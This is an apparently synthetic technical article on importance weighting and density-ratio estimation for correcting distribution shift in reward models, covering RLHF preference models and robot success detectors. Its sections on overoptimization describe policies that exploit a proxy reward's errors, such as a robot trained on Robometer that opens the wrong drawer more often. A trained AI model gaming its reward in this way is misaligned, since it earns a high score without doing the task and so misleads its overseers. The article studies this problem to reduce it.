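# Importance weighting and domain adaptation for reward models

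## Reward models, their labeled data and the data they meet later

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response, a state or a trajectory (the record of one whole attempt at a task). Developers fit it to examples that people have labeled, then use its scores in place of human judgments to train a policy, meaning the model or agent whose behavior they want to shape, or to select among the policy's outputs. A reward model can judge millions of examples, far more than the some thousands that people can, but those examples seldom resemble the labeled ones. The labeled examples come from one distribution, the source, and the reward model has to score accurately on another, the target. Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with this gap. Importance weighting, one of its older tools, makes some labeled examples count for more than others.

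### A preference model and a success detector

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the procedure (RLHF for short) into three steps: collect human feedback on a model's outputs, fit a reward model to the feedback, and train the policy to earn a high score. Typically an annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability of that choice:

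P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means that a wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the right response leads by two points and 2.13 when the wrong one does, so confident mistakes add far more to the total loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

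A success detector outputs the probability p that an attempt at a task succeeded. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, built one by fine-tuning Flamingo, a model that takes in both images and text, to answer yes or no to questions such as whether the robot had inserted the gear. People had marked the successful frames in about 100,000 robot episodes. Smaller projects use less data. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steers the robot and clicks a button when the task is complete; the images from that moment are labeled as successes and the rest as failures. *PAKT* (2026) describes a similar routine that yields about 1,500 success and 3,000 failure images per task, including near misses. The loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p for a success and −log(1 − p) for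 a failure. *PAKT* freezes the classifier before policy training starts, so its source data stay the same from then on.

### Training a policy on the score

A language-model policy π usually starts as a copy of a reference policy π_ref, and training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favors responses that π_ref would rarely write; β sets the price of moving away. The problem has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 1, a response that scores two points above a rival becomes about 7.4 times as common relative to it, whether it earned those points or the reward model overrated it. A simpler method, best-of-n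 sampling, leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and keeps the top scorer. By the usual formula its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for n = 1,000.

### Where source and target part

A simple case is a change of language between a reward model's training data and the data it later scores. In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model for English summaries after machine-translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 14.5% to about 20% when the responses were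 translated and fell slightly when only the prompts were. Poor translation may explain some of the loss, since it makes the summaries themselves worse. The larger effect of translating responses still matters, because a policy's responses change during training.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, tested reward models in 23 languages. Compared with English, performance fell by more than 8% on average for models with a classifier output and by 3% for general language models acting as judges. Newer reward models beat those baselines, according to *CroCo* (2026), but the problem remains. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, studied language models that output a probability for each option in a decision, which are closely related to reward models. All 25 models lost accuracy in all 13 languages other than English, from 1.6 points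 on average in Malay to 7.8 in Tamil, and their confidence fell only half as much. A confidence threshold that let through 5% errors in English let through 10% in Tamil. The same items were easier when translated by a language model than when translated by a person, so tests translated by a language model can make a reward model look safer than it is.

For robots, the equivalent change is a new camera or a rearranged table. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues also tested a conventional detector, tuned for the gear tasks, that scored 98% to 99% on gear insertion through the front camera. On footage from the back camera, it scored 78% for the small gear, 53% for the medium and 51% for the large, where guessing gives 50%. Adding two pegs and a board to the scene lowered its score by 4 to 27 points. The Flamingo detector, which had much broader pretraining, lost less than 10 points in every such test.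 Broad pretraining helps but has not closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a detector that scores 95.2% on a robot it knows from training and 78.2% on unfamiliar labs and robots, where its calibration error rises from 0.032 to 0.148. The same base model without the robot fine-tuning scored 79.4% on the unfamiliar set, so training on some 50,000 episodes brought no measurable gain there.

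The remaining cause is the policy itself, which can shift the data even if the prompts and cameras stay the same. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define the source as labeled prompts paired with the reference policy's responses, and the target as deployment prompts paired with the current policy's responses. They prove that the error in the average reward on the target is at most C times the root-mean-square error on the source. C² is the source average of the squared density ratio, which is the target probability of an input divided by its source probability. If one style of answer makes up 1% of the labeled responses and training raises it to 50%, C is about 5, and a source error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a target error of 0.5. In that worst case, the reward model's errors are concentrated in the responses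 the policy moves toward, and optimization tends to move the policy toward such errors. If the policy produces responses that the source could never contain, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the target error.

The actual damage varies considerably. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues tested their detectors on new agents doing familiar tasks in a simulated house and found no loss of accuracy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 steps of training, so it never overstated that accuracy. By contrast, in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained a cup-stacking robot with an unadapted general-purpose robot reward model, Robometer, and the robot's success rate fell from 45% to 5%. Robometer gave about half credit before any cup moved, apparently because some cups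 in the scene were already stacked.

### Three kinds of shift

Here x is an input (a prompt with its responses, or a video) and y is its label. The remedies differ mainly in their assumptions about what stays the same from source to target.

Under covariate shift, inputs change in frequency while the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, a preference dataset might contain only English questions while half of the target questions are in Tamil, with the better answer to each question unchanged. A reward model that is right on every input stays accurate under this shift, but if training reduced its errors on common source inputs by allowing more on rare ones, its accuracy falls when the rare ones become common. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to RLHF. If no setting of the reward model's parameters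 fits human judgment exactly, the best fit on the first policy's responses is generally not the best fit on a later policy's, even with unlimited labels on the first policy's responses.

Label shift means that the share of each label changes while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a success detector may be trained on images of which one-third show successful insertions, then used on a policy that has improved until 80% of its attempts succeed. Successful insertions still look the same. But for a blurry image that successes and failures produce equally often, the correct probability of success has risen from 0.33 to 0.80, so the old detector gives too low a reward. Label shift mostly doesn't affect preference models, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and "the first is better" can stay correct half of the time.

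The labeling rule can also change, which machine-learning texts often call concept shift. For example, a lab might have counted a memory module as inserted once it sat in the slot, but now also require the latches to be closed. Some of the same images would then get different labels.

Comparing the inputs in the labeled data with those in the unlabeled target data reveals covariate shift directly. Inferring label shift from unlabeled data requires assuming that successes and failures each look as they did before. Under that assumption, more images that look like successes imply a higher success rate. But the same images are also compatible with covariate shift, under which the blurry image should keep its value of 0.33. Choosing between the two corrections therefore requires knowledge of how the data arose or a few target labels. A change in the labeling rule may not affect the inputs at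 all, in which case no amount of unlabeled data will reveal it.

### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls. Observing it requires measuring the true quality of the policy's outputs at many points in training, and human labels on that scale cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, and their protocol became the standard one. They treated this model's score as the true quality and called it the gold reward. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized against each proxy while tracking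 the gold reward.

As the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of that divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL coefficient above). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner along the same curve and did not measurably improve the curve, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend on their training settings.

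Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, raising the proxy score would still raise the gold score, only more slowly. In their example, longer answers are always better among the labeled examples, and a proxy trained on them may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Adaptation methods therefore have a real problem to address, but label noise also limits the gain, and better coverage of the target distribution does not remove that noise.

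The protocol's weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so it may share errors with its proxies and can fail to reflect what people want. Researchers still use the protocol because it is cheap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, applied it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that with M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but not a trained policy.

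In a robotics example, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used Robometer's score to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. The success rate rose by 10.2 points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. A single quality curve would miss this second increase. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised only the success rate. On a physical arm, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8% before training. This is one of several ways in which accuracy on labels can mislead, since Robometer had separated successes from failures well overall.

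### Few labels, plenty of target data

The direct remedy for these problems is to label new examples from the target. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The supply of labels limits this approach. Casper and colleagues note that a fixed budget forces a choice between the quality of feedback and the coverage of long conversations. Robot failures are even harder to collect, and large robot datasets contain mostly successes. For the most careful kind of example, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had an operator guide the arm by hand through a failure, put every object back, replay the motion for the camera and then have a person grade it. They collected five trajectories per task this way. The law that Aouad and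 colleagues fitted also suggests slow returns from more labels, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

Unlabeled target data accumulate whenever the system runs, because each user prompt or robot attempt adds a target input without a label. Methods that use these inputs still have to compete with labeling a small number of target items, which can be surprisingly effective. Du, Nguyen and colleagues used 200 labeled items per language to reset the confidence thresholds, which brought accuracy on accepted answers back to 94.7% but meant accepting far fewer answers in Tamil. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted Robometer with five or ten labeled trajectories per task, some of which were only human videos or simulations, and average robot success after training rose from 40% to between 60% and 73%.

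The methods that need no new target labels fall into five families. Importance weighting multiplies each labeled example's training loss by a factor, usually the density ratio, so that examples typical of the target count for more. Label-shift correction estimates the new success rate from a detector's outputs on unlabeled attempts and adjusts the detector's probabilities to match. Invariant representation learning trains a model to use features that work similarly in source and target, for instance by domain-adversarial training, which penalizes features that let a second network distinguish source from target. Data augmentation and domain randomization vary the training images, texts or simulations so widely that the target becomes one more variation. Self-training and related methods learn from the target inputs, often through pseudo-labels, which a model assigns instead of a person.

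## Importance weighting and its cost in variance

Importance weighting begins with a rearrangement of the loss. Let p_S(x) be the probability of an input x in the source, p_T(x) its probability in the target, and ℓ(x, y) a reward model's loss on x when the label is y. Developers want a low average loss on the target. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns that into an average over the source:

target loss = Σ p_T(x) · p(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

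= Σ p_S(x) · p(y | x) · w(x) · ℓ(x, y), where w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

The last line is the source average of w(x) · ℓ(x, y). The labeled examples are drawn from the source, so their weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the target loss for any fixed reward model. "Unbiased" means correct on average over many possible datasets, and the estimate from a single dataset can still be far off. Training minimizes this weighted average instead of the plain one.

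The rearrangement depends on three assumptions. First, the source and target must share a labeling rule, because both lines contain the same p(y | x). If the rule has changed, weighting only gives more emphasis to labels that may be wrong. Second, the source must give some probability to every input that the target can produce, because weighting can't add missing examples. Third, we have to know the ratio w(x).

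Language models make the last premise unusually easy to meet. If the prompts stay the same and only the policy has changed, the weight of a pair of responses a and b is

w = [π_new(a) · π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) · π_old(b)]

where each probability is conditional on the prompt. This is the weight in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and both policies can compute their part of it exactly. The support premise also holds on paper, because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. That is little help in practice if the new policy's favorite answer had a probability of one in a trillion under the old one, since no dataset of ordinary size will contain it.

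### When weights change the answer

Suppose annotators have labeled 100 pairs of responses. The longer response is better in 90 pairs, say those answering requests for explanations, and the shorter one is better in the 10 pairs answering yes-or-no questions. The reward model has a single parameter θ and scores a response as θ times its length, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of length. The model therefore predicts that the longer response wins with probability σ(θ). The best fit sets this probability to 0.9, so θ = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20.

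If the target contains 20% explanations and 80% yes-or-no questions, the weights are 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 for explanations and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for yes-or-no questions. The 90 explanation pairs have a total weight of 20 and the other 10 pairs a total of 80, so the fit becomes θ = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The unweighted model picks the right response in 20% of target pairs and the weighted model in 80%. More labels from the same source would not have helped the unweighted model, because its estimate would have converged to θ = 2.20.

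A model with a separate length parameter for each kind of prompt learns that longer explanations are better and that shorter yes-or-no answers are better, with or without weights. Every explanation pair has the same weight, so weighting scales up or down the part of the loss that depends on the explanation parameter and leaves its best value where it was. (Labels that agree perfectly would push both parameters toward infinity, so in practice a penalty or an early stop sets their size. Weights can affect the size but not the sign.)

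The one-parameter model is misspecified, which means that no value of its parameter reproduces the true label probabilities on every input. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that in the limit of large samples, the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model, while uniform weights, which give ordinary training, are best for a correctly specified one. Tian (2024) gives a short argument for the correctly specified case. The true parameters have the lowest expected loss on any single input, because the loss of any other setting exceeds theirs by a KL divergence, which is never negative. They therefore also have the lowest expected loss averaged over any distribution of inputs. For moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between uniform weights and the density ratio, and Shimodaira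 proposed choosing them with an information criterion, an estimate of the expected loss.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, for a broad class of well-specified models, no method beats unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Weighted training is optimal in that sense only under certain kinds of misspecification, and their guarantee for it requires a bounded density ratio.

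Their error formula also shows how much the shift itself increases the error. For each parameter, it divides the target loss's sensitivity to that parameter by the information the source data provides about it, then adds the results. In the two-parameter model, with a little label noise so that the parameters are finite, the sum is 0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2. With labels from the target, it would be 2. So 100 source pairs give about the same target error as 24 target pairs would, and weighting cannot make up the difference.

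Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to count as approximately well specified, which would make weights mostly pointless for a large reward model. But a Bradley-Terry model can be misspecified however large its network is, because it gives each response one score and so cannot represent annotators who prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The theorem also assumes enough labels to determine every parameter, and reward models with billions of parameters have far fewer. If a network fits all its training labels, though, every term of its loss is already near zero, so reweighting the terms changes little. This is consistent with findings that weights lose their effect in deep networks.

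### Effective sample size

In the weighted fit, 10 pairs supply 80% of the total weight. The effective sample size expresses this kind of concentration as a number of examples. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives it from a weighted average of independent values that all have variance σ². With fixed weights, the average has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². A plain average of n_e values has variance σ²/n_e, and setting the two equal gives

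n_e = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 100 pairs this is 100² / (90 · 0.222² + 10 · 8²) = 10,000 / 644, or about 15.5.

The formula is a rule of thumb, because it assumes that the noise in an example is unrelated to its weight. It is too pessimistic in the example above, where the heavily weighted pairs all have the same label and so add less noise than the formula assumes. The 100 source pairs determine θ about as precisely as 56 target pairs would. That number falls to about 25 if annotators mislabel a random 10% of pairs, and to 15.5 if the labels are pure noise. Real preference data should fall toward the lower end of this range, since people often disagree about which of two responses is better.

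Much worse ratios are common. Owen used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a ten-task software project expected to take about 18 days would take more than 70. The first attempt drew 10,000 simulated projects with every task's average duration multiplied by four. The effective sample size was 4.9, and one simulated project had 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path and drawing 200,000 projects raised the effective sample size to 7,470. Owen could choose a better source distribution, but a reward model's developers are usually limited to the distribution of whichever policy generated the labeled responses.

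### What the bounds depend on

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, asked how far the weighted loss can stray from the true target loss. Their simplest answer depends on the largest possible weight, W. For one fixed model, n examples and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted loss + W · √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

If W doubles, keeping the error term constant takes four times as many examples. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* proves a bound of this type for a reward model trained with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, and W multiplies every term in the bound.

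The largest weight can give far too bleak a picture if few examples have it. Cortes and colleagues therefore derived a second bound from the average squared weight, d₂:

target loss ≤ weighted loss + 2W · log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 · d₂ · log(1/δ) / n)

W now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. The quantity d₂ is the exponential of the second-order Rényi divergence, which measures how far the target is from the source, and it equals the C² in the bound of Tang and colleagues. The average weight is always 1, so the variance of the weights is d₂ − 1 and the effective sample size is roughly n/d₂. If one kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the source and 5% of the target, W is 50 but d₂ is only 3.4. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the error term is then 0.61 in the first bound and 0.055 in the second.

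Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error. Under mild conditions, there is a small, fixed chance that the weighted loss of some model in the class differs from its target loss by at least √((d₂ − 1) / (4n)), so a better proof can't remove the dependence on d₂.

Weights often have no upper limit. If d₂ is finite, the error term in Cortes and colleagues' bound shrinks as n^(−3/8), slightly slower than the usual n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4 times. If d₂ is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee. For Gaussian distributions, this happens when the source's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 of the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios above and below this threshold on a simple two-dimensional classification task, using exact weights. At a ratio of 0.75, weighted training converged fairly quickly. At 0.3, its error was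 still close to 50% after 5,000 examples, no better than guessing. A narrow source occasionally produces a point far from its center, and that point receives such a large weight that it almost determines the model by itself.

### Trading variance for bias

Most practical versions of importance weighting make the weights less extreme. The resulting estimate varies less from dataset to dataset, but it is no longer an estimate of the target loss.

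Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. Since p_S · (p_T/p_S)^η = p_S^(1−η) · p_T^η, flattening amounts to training for a distribution partway between source and target, where η = 0 is ordinary training and η = 1 is full weighting. Relative weights divide the target probability by a mixture of the two distributions, p_T / (a · p_T + (1 − a) · p_S), which can never exceed 1/a. Applied to the 100 pairs, these methods give:

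| Weights | Explanations | Yes-or-no questions | θ | Effective sample size | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 100 | 1.86 |
| Full | 0.222 | 8 | −1.39 | 15.5 | 0.50 |
| Clipped at 4 | 0.222 | 4 | −0.69 | 21.9 | 0.54 |
| Relative, a = 0.1 | 0.241 | 4.71 | −0.77 | 20.8 | 0.53 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.471 | 2.83 | 0.41 | 50 | 0.84 |

Flattening by a half more than triples the effective sample size, but it gets the sign wrong and has a higher loss than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. The sign is correctly negative only when η is above 0.61. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* uses η = 0.001, which would make the two weights here 0.998 and 1.002. That is almost the same as ordinary training, although weights for whole responses span a much wider range. The loss column shows only the bias, because the example contains exactly the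 expected 90 and 10 pairs. With real samples, full weighting would sometimes have a loss much higher than 0.50.

Whether clipping helps depends on where the large weights come from. When Cortes and colleagues clipped exact weights, performance did not change until they capped the largest 1%, and then it got worse. They expect clipping to be more useful when large weights are errors in an estimated ratio. They also propose sorting the weights into groups of equal size and giving each example its group's average. The number of groups controls the amount of weighting, from none with a single group to full weighting with one group per example. When they chose this number by cross-validation, the method learned faster than full weighting on the easier version of their task. Cross-validation generally needs care here, because unweighted held-out source examples measure the source loss, and weighting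 them brings the variance back.

Relative weights are also the correct weights for a dataset in which a fraction a of the examples came from the target. Owen describes collecting such a dataset, under the name of defensive mixtures. Drawing 10 of the 100 pairs from the target would help more than relative weighting alone, because the weights would still be 0.241 and 4.71 but the estimate would be unbiased, with an effective sample size of about 26.

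In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) used relative ratios to train a policy directly from preferred and rejected responses, where plain ratios had caused sudden spikes in the gradient. They point out that the common practice of gradient clipping can't replace relative ratios, because it shrinks the total gradient after a few examples with huge ratios have already determined its direction, while a relative ratio limits each example's contribution before the gradients are summed.

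Self-normalization divides every weight by the sum of the weights. It is necessary when the density ratio is known only up to a constant factor, and it introduces a bias that vanishes quickly as the sample grows (Elvira, 2018). It helps less with training than with measurement, because dividing all the weights by the same number changes the estimated loss but not which parameters minimize it, unless there is also a penalty term whose relative strength changes. Self-normalization also does not fix a bad match between source and target. If the target lies far from all the labeled examples, the raw weights are all close to zero, and after normalization the largest one dominates.

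### Long responses

The weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the variance of that sum grows with length. If the log weights follow a normal distribution with variance s², the average squared weight is exp(s²), and the effective share of the data is exp(−s²).

Suppose the log ratio of each token has a variance of 0.05 and the tokens are independent. This is a modest change, typically making a token about 25% more likely or 20% less likely. A pair of 100-token responses has 200 tokens, so s² = 10 and the share is exp(−10), or 0.0045%. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* used 278,496 labeled pairs, which under these assumptions would have an effective sample size of about 13. Doubling the length of the responses would reduce this to about 0.0006. The effective sample size of an actual dataset can't fall below 1, so in practice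 one pair would have nearly all the weight.

Best-of-n sampling gives a similar answer without assuming a normal distribution. If no two responses tie, the average squared weight of a best-of-n response is n²/(2n − 1), and for a pair it is the square of that. The same 278,496 pairs have an effective sample size of about 4,100 when the target is best-of-16 and about one when it is best-of-1,000.

Variance is a strict standard because rare, enormous weights can dominate it. Owen cites a less strict one from Chatterjee and Diaconis, who measure the typical size of the error and find that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) examples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the source. In the token example the divergence is s²/2 = 5 nats, so the requirement is about 150 pairs rather than 22,000. This is closer to a minimum, since far fewer pairs would almost certainly fail, while the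 number that guarantees success in their theorem is trillions of times larger.

Flattening raises the effective share quickly because it multiplies the variance of the log weights by η². In the token example, η = 0.5 raises the share from 0.0045% to 8%, and η = 0.26 raises it to half. Flattening also moves the training target back toward the source, so the correction is smaller.

Direct measurements of the problem exist for policy gradients, but not for reward models. Reinforcement learning usually reuses a batch of responses for several updates, so the policy drifts from the version that wrote them. GRPO, a widely used training method, corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by its density ratio. Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026) compared that correction with leaving the ratio out in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*. They took a 4-billion-parameter model early in its training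 on math problems, drew 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, and applied 31 updates. During these updates, they compared both gradient estimates with one from fresh responses by the updated policy.

The error of the weighted estimate grew with drift. In a model trained without ratios, its squared bias was 15 to 27 times the noise level from the eighth update on, while the squared bias of the unweighted estimate stayed below 2 times that level. By the sixteenth update, the weighted estimate had 2.5 times the mean squared error of the unweighted one. In a model trained with GRPO, it had only 1.3 times the error, and after four to eight updates the weighted estimate was better. The probe covered only two checkpoints at that stage of training, with one fresh batch for each comparison.

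The growing error was mostly bias, not variance. GRPO's ratio corrects for the choice of each token but not for the probability of the text before it, which avoids the enormous variance of the full product of token ratios. Xie and colleagues also measured the size of that product. After 31 updates, the average ratio per token was within about 1% of 1, but the log ratio of a whole response averaged 8.6 to 11.7 in absolute value, which corresponds to a product roughly 5,000 to 120,000 times larger or smaller than 1.

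The ratio affected the finished policies too. On coding problems with 32 updates per batch, under both clipping rules that Xie and colleagues tried, training with ratios collapsed to between 0% and 23% accuracy, while training without them reached 65% to 67%. On math the differences were smaller, from 82% for standard GRPO without its KL penalty to 87% for the ratio-free method, and changing only the clipping rule closed most of the gap. A reward model reweighted for a later policy has to correct for this kind of drift over many batches rather than one.

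## Estimating density ratios between labeled and visited states

Importance weighting needs a density ratio for every labeled example. Developers usually have labeled source inputs, unlabeled target inputs and no formula for either distribution, so they have to estimate the ratio.

### When the policy's probabilities are known

Density ratios are easy to compute for language models because a response's exact probability can be calculated under both policies. If a response's log probability is −118 under the new policy and −120 under the old one, the ratio of new to old is e², or about 7.4.

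This works only if the developers still have the policy that wrote the labeled responses and know how they sampled from it. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, and top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens, gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. Preference datasets often mix responses from several models. If half came from each of two known models, the denominator is the average of the two models' probabilities. The denominator can't be computed for text written by people or by a model whose probabilities are unavailable. The policies' probabilities also cover only responses, so a change in the prompts needs its own factor. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ratios for sequences, therefore distinguishes methods that compute the ratio directly from known probabilities from those that learn it from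 samples.

### A classifier as a ratio estimator

Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them works badly for images or text. *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2009) points out that density estimation is hard in high dimensions, and a small error in a tiny denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. Direct methods estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

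The most common one trains a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. Let p(x) be its probability that x came from the target. In the pooled data, inputs like x come from the target in proportion to n_target · p_T(x) and from the source in proportion to n_source · p_S(x). The odds p/(1 − p) of an ideal classifier equal the quotient of these two numbers, so

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) · p(x) / (1 − p(x))

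With 10,000 labeled robot images and 2,000 unlabeled ones from a new laboratory, a labeled image gets a weight of 5 · p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that it comes from the new laboratory. The weight is 3.3 at p = 0.4 and 0.26 at p = 0.05. It is 1 at p = 1/6, the share of target images in the pool. The weight is very sensitive to p near 1, rising from 245 at p = 0.98 to 495 at p = 0.99.

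The classifier should score only labeled examples that were not in its training set, because a large network can memorize which images were source images, and the importance weights of those images then shrink toward zero.

The choice of input features matters as much. If the new laboratory's camera prints a date in the corner of each image, the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly from the date alone, even though the date is irrelevant to success. Developers can avoid this by giving the classifier a representation of the image that leaves out such details. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) notes that an invertible transformation leaves the ratio unchanged. A representation that discards information gives each source input the average weight of all source inputs that share its representation. These weights vary less, and they remain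 correct if the discarded details affect neither the right label nor the reward model's score.

### Matching averages and fitting the ratio

Kernel mean matching, the method of Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, needs no classifier. It picks a weight for each source example so that the weighted average of the source features comes as close as possible to the average of the target features. With φ(x) for the feature vector of x, it minimizes

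‖ (1/n_source) · Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_target) · Σ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

while keeping each weight between 0 and a chosen maximum and the average weight near 1. In the earlier example of 100 labeled pairs, a single feature marking yes-or-no questions is enough. Its weighted average has to rise from 10% to 80%, which gives the same weights as before, 8 and 0.222. In practice a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, stands in for a very long list of features. The method produces weights only for the examples at hand, and a new example requires solving the problem again.

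KLIEP (Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure) instead fits the ratio as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centered on target inputs. It chooses the bumps' heights to maximize the average log ratio over the target inputs, while keeping the average ratio over the source inputs at 1. Without that constraint, the fit could improve its score by raising the function everywhere. Developers can choose the bumps' width by testing the fit on held-out target inputs, which are usually plentiful.

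uLSIF (unconstrained least-squares importance fitting) minimizes the squared error between a function g and the true ratio w. The true ratio is unknown, but it drops out, because the source average of w · g is the target average of g. Apart from a constant, the squared error is therefore

½ · (source average of g²) − (target average of g)

Both terms are averages over available data. If g is a weighted sum of bumps, the best heights solve a system of linear equations, so no iterative training is needed. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) gives the solution with a penalty λ on large heights. For the 100 pairs, with one height per kind of question, the heights are 0.2/(0.9 + λ) for explanations and 0.8/(0.1 + λ) for yes-or-no questions. Without the penalty, these are the exact weights, about 0.22 and 8. With λ = 0.1 they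 become 0.2 and 4, so a mild penalty halves the weight of the rare yes-or-no questions but barely changes the weight of the common explanations.

Yamada and colleagues show that the error of such fits depends on the largest value of the true ratio, which may have no upper limit. Their method, RuLSIF, therefore fits the relative ratio, which cannot exceed 1/α when the target makes up a share α of the denominator. In their one-dimensional tests, with 300 samples from each distribution, the estimates generally improved as α rose from 0 to 0.5 and 0.95. However, the relative ratio is smoother and easier to estimate partly because it contains less of the correction. With α = 0.5, the weights in the 100 pairs would be 0.36 and 1.78, and the one-parameter reward model would again prefer longer answers to every question.

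When Takahashi and colleagues train a policy with relative ratios, the bound also limits how far the policy moves, because the loss stops raising a preferred response's probability once it reaches 1/α times the reference policy's.

### From action ratios to visitation ratios

A robot's labeled data often consist of whole attempts. The probability of an attempt is the probability of its starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each next state. If only the policy has changed, everything but the action probabilities cancels:

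w(attempt) = product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The variance of this product of step ratios grows exponentially with the number of steps, as it does with the number of tokens in a long response. If the steps are independent and the average squared step ratio is 1.1, then 100,000 labeled attempts of 100 steps each have an effective sample size of about 7.

The ratio also fails if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took. If the new policy takes that action in 1% of its attempts, the labeled data contain no information about that 1%, but the other 99% can still have ordinary weights. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that one such gap makes the two distributions over attempts mutually singular, which would mean that they share no attempts.

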